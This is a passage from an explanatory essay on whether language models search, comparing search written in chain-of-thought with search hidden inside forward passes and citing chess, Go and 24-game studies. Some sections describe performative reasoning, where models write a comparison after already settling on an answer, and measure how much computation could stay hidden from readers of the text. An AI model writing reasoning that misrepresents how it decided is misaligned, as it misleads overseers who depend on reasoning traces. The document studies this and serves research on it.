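Even this extension would count some classifiers as searching. In an image classifier, a feature for feathers might suppress a feature for fur, which would otherwise lower the score for "bird". One could describe this as closing one option to reopen another. To exclude it, a researcher would have to say that "has fur" is evidence about the photograph and not an option open to the network, which is the same judgement used to decide that "spider" was not a candidate answer. Keeping the specialists' two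 terms avoids stretching "search" this far, but then a network could solve hard problems, and even take on new goals, without searching.

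## Is search in written reasoning the same as search within a forward pass?

In the 24 game, a player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, a language model might write "12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19, which isn't 24", then try "8 × (2 + 13 − 12) = 24" and stop. This is generate-and-test, and a reader can see each candidate and the model's verdict on it in the text, without using a probe.

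After each forward pass, code outside the network adds the new token to the text. Once the model has written "19, which isn't 24", it can read those words in later passes, so a failed attempt can change what it tries next. Unlike a search within one pass, a written search doesn't have to fit into a fixed number of layers, and it can use the same weights to evaluate every attempt.

### Where does the system end?

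Whether search in written reasoning is internal depends on what counts as the system. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of search using a transformer trained at Google DeepMind to play chess and other board games. In external search, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search. The program stores the tree and decides which position to examine next, while the model lists the legal moves, values them and works out the position after each. In what the paper calls internal search, the model writes out the entire search in a single call, meaning one request to the model. Answering that request takes many forward passes, so the search is internal to the model and its text but not to a forward pass.

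| System | Where the candidates are | What scores them | What decides where to look next |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | In the activations, if anywhere | Some part of the network, if anything | The network's layers |
| The model with its text | In sentences | The model, in later passes | The model, through what it writes |
| The model with a search program | In the program's records | Usually the model, on request | The program |

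Tree of Thoughts is a well-known example of a language model combined with a search program. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes it as a division of labour between a search agent and the model. The agent is ordinary code that keeps the tree and chooses which branch to extend. The model proposes next steps and estimates how promising they are, but keeps no record between requests. In the 24 game, the agent might prompt the model for five opening steps, such as 13 − 12 = 1, prompt it again to rate each one, and continue with the best two. The combined system searches, but the code runs the search rather than the model, as it did in the chess player that scored the position after each legal move.

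I think it is reasonable to count the written text as part of the system, although written reasoning also relies on code outside the network to pick each token and feed it back. That code does the same thing whether the model is writing a search or a poem, and it has no list of attempts or scores for them. Barnett made a similar allowance for people when he accepted that someone who compares options in a spreadsheet is using an explicit objective, even though much of the comparison is on the screen.

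One can also measure how much computation happens between readable points, without choosing a boundary. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a Google DeepMind proposal to find the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something interpretable, such as a written token. Suppose a model has 60 layers and writes 1,000 tokens. If each layer counts as one step, the whole chain can be 60,000 steps long, but at most about 60 consecutive steps can happen without passing through a written token. If the model fed back continuous thoughts instead of words, all 60,000 steps could be hidden. This measure gives an upper bound on how many consecutive steps of a search could be hidden, but it doesn't show whether the model searches.

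### A chess search in text

Schultz and colleagues trained the model to do internal search by having it produce minimax trees written as text. The prompt gives a position, how many moves to explore at each point (breadth), and how far ahead to look (depth). The table shows a simplified, invented example with a breadth of 2 and a depth of 1.

| What the model writes | Example |
|---|---|
| Its moves and their estimated values | A 60%, B 55%, C 30% |
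| The position after A, with values for the replies | The best reply gives the opponent a 65% chance |
| The position after B, with values for the replies | The best reply gives the opponent a 48% chance |
| The results carried back to the start | A 35%, B 52% |
| The chosen move | B |

The model first rated move A higher, but it preferred B after examining the replies. It also used its first scores to choose to explore A and B but not C. This meets the stricter definition of search, under which early scores affect which candidates the model considers next.

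The model wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. In one real position, it first rated a move to d6 highest. After looking one step further along its three best lines, it found a capture on g6 that was the only winning move. Its playing strength rose with the size of the tree, which suggests that the tree helps, though a larger tree also gives the model more forward passes. A more direct test would be to change one of the written values and see whether the chosen move changes.

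Two earlier projects from 2024, Searchformer and Stream of Search, trained models on written records of searches through simpler problems. In all three cases the designers supplied the search, as in TreeQN. Training for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 instead mostly rewards good final answers. If their text contains a search, training reinforced it because it helped produce good answers, and nobody specified its format.

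### How systematic are reasoning models?

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that these models wander. By their definition, a systematic exploration takes only permitted steps, reaches a solution, and includes nothing that doesn't help to find a solution or rule out an alternative. They illustrate the cost of wandering with a tree that has *d* levels of two-way choices and *m* solutions. If *q* is the chance that the model doesn't skip a branch it needs, its chance of finding a solution is

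1 − (1 − *q*^(*d*−1))^*m*.

With ten solutions and *q* = 0.9, the model succeeds almost always at 5 levels, 77% of the time at 20, and 15% of the time at 40. The formula treats the solutions as independent, which isn't quite right because they can share branches. It still explains how a model could look reliable on short problems and then fail abruptly on longer ones.

In their case studies of the 24 game with 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude Sonnet 3.7 kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 after finding that it equals 19. QwQ-32B alternated between two attempts 90 times, until it ran out of tokens. A search program would normally keep a list of what it had tried, whereas a reasoning model has to pick that information out of its earlier text.

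The models above date from early 2025. Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TsuGO*, tested newer ones on 600 Go problems in which the player must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. On the easy problems, Kimi-K2.5 got 52.0% right when it could choose from four moves, but 27.8% when it had to find the move itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80% to 65% on the easy problems and from 33% to 19% on the hard ones. Bai and colleagues attribute such drops to poorly organised search. But KataGo, a strong Go program that does search, fell from 97% to 49% on the easy problems with a budget of 200 visits per problem, so a large drop is weak evidence that a model searches badly. Choosing from four moves is an easier problem, and random guesses would be right about a quarter of the time.

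Bai and colleagues also converted the written reasoning into search trees and scored each tree for search efficiency. The score rewards spending effort on the correct move, trying it first and reaching it early. It matched accuracy better than a measure based on token count did. This is expected, because a model that identified the correct move and considered no others should score close to the maximum. The score measures how well a model directs its effort, which may depend on knowledge it had before writing anything.

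*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a less familiar game, in which players try to get four in a row on a 4 by 9 board. The researchers extracted search trees from 9,696 reasoning traces by 14 models. The models looked at most 1.78 moves ahead on average, counting each side's turn as one move. Earlier research had estimated 4 to 6 for people, but it inferred their search trees from the moves they played, not from written reasoning. Models that considered more first moves won more games. Once the researchers controlled for this, looking further ahead made no detectable difference.

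### Answering without writing

An early experiment, posted on an online forum, compared written search with hidden search on a task that has clear candidates and scores. Each option was a position number and a list of digits, and the model had to find the option whose chosen digit was largest. Positions counted from zero, so the options might be:

- A: position 2 in 3, 2, 1
- B: position 0 in 2, 1, 3
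- C: position 1 in 2, 3, 1

Their scores are 1, 2 and 3, so the answer is C. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo both did much better when they explained their reasoning first. When they had to answer at once, GPT-3.5-turbo couldn't do the task, and GPT-4-turbo could do it to some extent, but only if the instructions came before the options.

The order matters because a model given the instructions first can score each option as it reads, using the same weights at each option's position. If the instructions come last, it has only a few positions left to score all the options. However, GPT-4-turbo also had trouble finding the digit for just one option when the instructions came last, so its failure may have had little to do with comparing options.

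Later models can do much more without written reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 907 mostly easy competition math problems. It solved 45% when it had to answer immediately and 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 could solve half of the problems that take a strong high school student about 3.5 minutes, and that this time had been doubling every nine months. In a more recent informal test without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering questions that require several linked facts.

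Greenblatt also found that Opus 4.5 solved 51% of problems instead of 45% when the prompt included a count from 1 to 300 after the problem. Repeating the problem five times had the same effect. The count adds no information about the problem, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute before it answers. The longest chain of hidden steps stays the same length, because information still passes through the same number of layers. The extra positions could hold different candidates, but nobody has shown that they do, and the benefit may come entirely from better arithmetic.

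These results measure how hard a problem a model can solve, not whether it compares answers. For example, when the problem was repeated in the prompt, Opus 4.5 worked out how many ways an octopus's eight tentacles can be handcuffed in pairs. A model could find the answer by listing all 105 ways or by multiplying 7 by 5 by 3.

### Do the written verdicts decide the answer?

A model might write out a search after it has settled on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B using multiple-choice questions. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations at each point in the reasoning. They also made the models answer early, and asked another model to judge from the text alone whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

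On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly require recall, the probes and the early answers were often right long before there was any sign of the answer in the text. In 215 of 522 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in the answer was high from the first step, but the model went through all four options three times. The text looks like a careful comparison, but the model had apparently already settled on its answer.

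On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became readable from the activations at about the same rate as it became clear from the text. The two rates differed by 0.012, compared with 0.417 on the easier questions. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern less strongly, with a difference of 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.435 on the easier questions.

Other results are also mixed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe can sometimes read the final answer before the written reasoning starts. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine models settled on an answer internally with when they wrote it. The two times often differed, most commonly because the model kept writing after it had settled. But *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) gave models growing portions of their own reasoning, and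 for almost all the models the probability of the final answer rose as they received more, which wouldn't happen if they had always decided beforehand.

Interventions give better evidence, and they are easier to do on text than on activations because a researcher can delete a paragraph and run the model again. Chen and colleagues did this with three models playing four-in-a-row.

| Text removed | Share of moves that changed in the three models |
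|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The final decision and everything about the most discussed rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The final decision and the deeper look-ahead for the chosen move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |

The discussion of the chosen move clearly affects the choice. The closing statement hardly matters, presumably because the earlier text has already made the choice clear. Deeper look-ahead hardly matters either, which is consistent with the researchers' other analysis. Suppose a model values the board at 5 after move A and 4 after move B, but the opponent's best reply would reduce these values to 1 and 3. A minimax search would choose B, while a short-sighted rule that ignores replies would choose A. When the researchers fitted both rules to the models' moves, the short-sighted rule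 predicted better for every model. Only the short-sighted rule was right on 1,236 turns, and only minimax was right on 512. So the models wrote parts of a deeper search but didn't use the results to choose the first move. Chen and colleagues note that this could be sensible if the models make too many mistakes when they imagine later positions.

The deletions don't show whether the models compare moves. Deleting a rejected move has little effect, but this is consistent with a comparison, since removing the loser wouldn't change the winner. Deleting the chosen move removes both the candidate and its evaluation, so the model might just be picking a move that the text discusses favourably or at length. Researchers could separate these explanations by leaving every move in place and changing only a verdict, for instance from "this lets the opponent win" to "this blocks the opponent". If the model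 then switched to a move it had rejected, the written verdict would be acting as a score.

In other tasks, changing direction seems to matter more than any single calculation. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had a model restart its reasoning 100 times from each sentence in 20 solutions to mathematics problems. They compared the model's final answers when it kept a sentence with its answers when it wrote something different. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that abandoned an approach, affected the final answer more than calculations did. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by counting five digits of four bits each, or 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. The multiplication was correct, so the model could only fix the error by questioning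 its assumption that every digit needs four bits.

Boppana and colleagues found that such changes of direction were about twice as common, per step, in reasoning where the probe's confidence wasn't consistently high, which suggests that they usually reflect real uncertainty. But in some tests the written change tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction, and in others it came first. A sentence such as "wait, that's wrong" may therefore cause a change of mind in some cases and describe one that has already happened in others.

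### Is there a hidden comparison behind each word?

The network makes a comparison at every token in a trivial sense, because it scores its whole vocabulary each time. It may also compare whole moves or approaches before it writes the name of one.

A model's forward passes select which candidates it writes down. An empty four-in-a-row board has 36 possible moves, so if a model discusses only four, its forward passes have already left out the other 32. Chen and colleagues found that the fewer moves a model discussed, the more a list of those moves helped to predict its choice. For models that discuss few moves, selecting those moves may be the decisive step. When the researchers deleted everything about the chosen move from the written reasoning, the models still chose it in 40% to 68% of cases. They may have relied on an earlier description of the board, or worked out the move again without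 writing.

In written reasoning, forward passes produce the evaluations as well as the options. When a model writes that a move is bad, the reader sees the judgement but not how the network reached it. The network might have recognised a familiar pattern or compared several possible replies to the move. Even when the written search has an obvious evaluator, much of the preference for some options over others can come from the unwritten process that proposes them.

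There is little direct evidence of hidden comparisons during written reasoning. *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes on activations from 12 datasets to predict later words, the final answer and the length of the reasoning, and reported that models have no global plan. This makes it less likely that models compare complete solutions before writing out the best one, but they could still compare a few next steps.

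A model that runs some of its layers repeatedly before answering gives a hint of what hidden search might look like. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the model spread its probability over several answers, began to favour one, and then switched to another in 32% of cases, without writing anything. Replacing the wrong answers with unrelated ones shortened the exploration by 54%. However, the questions were multiple-choice, so the prompt supplied the options. A network that gradually improved its estimate of a single answer could also switch between options.

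Researchers could test whether a model compares possible attempts in its activations before writing one. In the 24 game, they would look in the activations for a second calculation besides the one the model was about to write, strengthen it, and check whether the model wrote that one instead. They would then change how promising the activations represent it to be, without changing the calculation itself, and check whether the model still wrote it.
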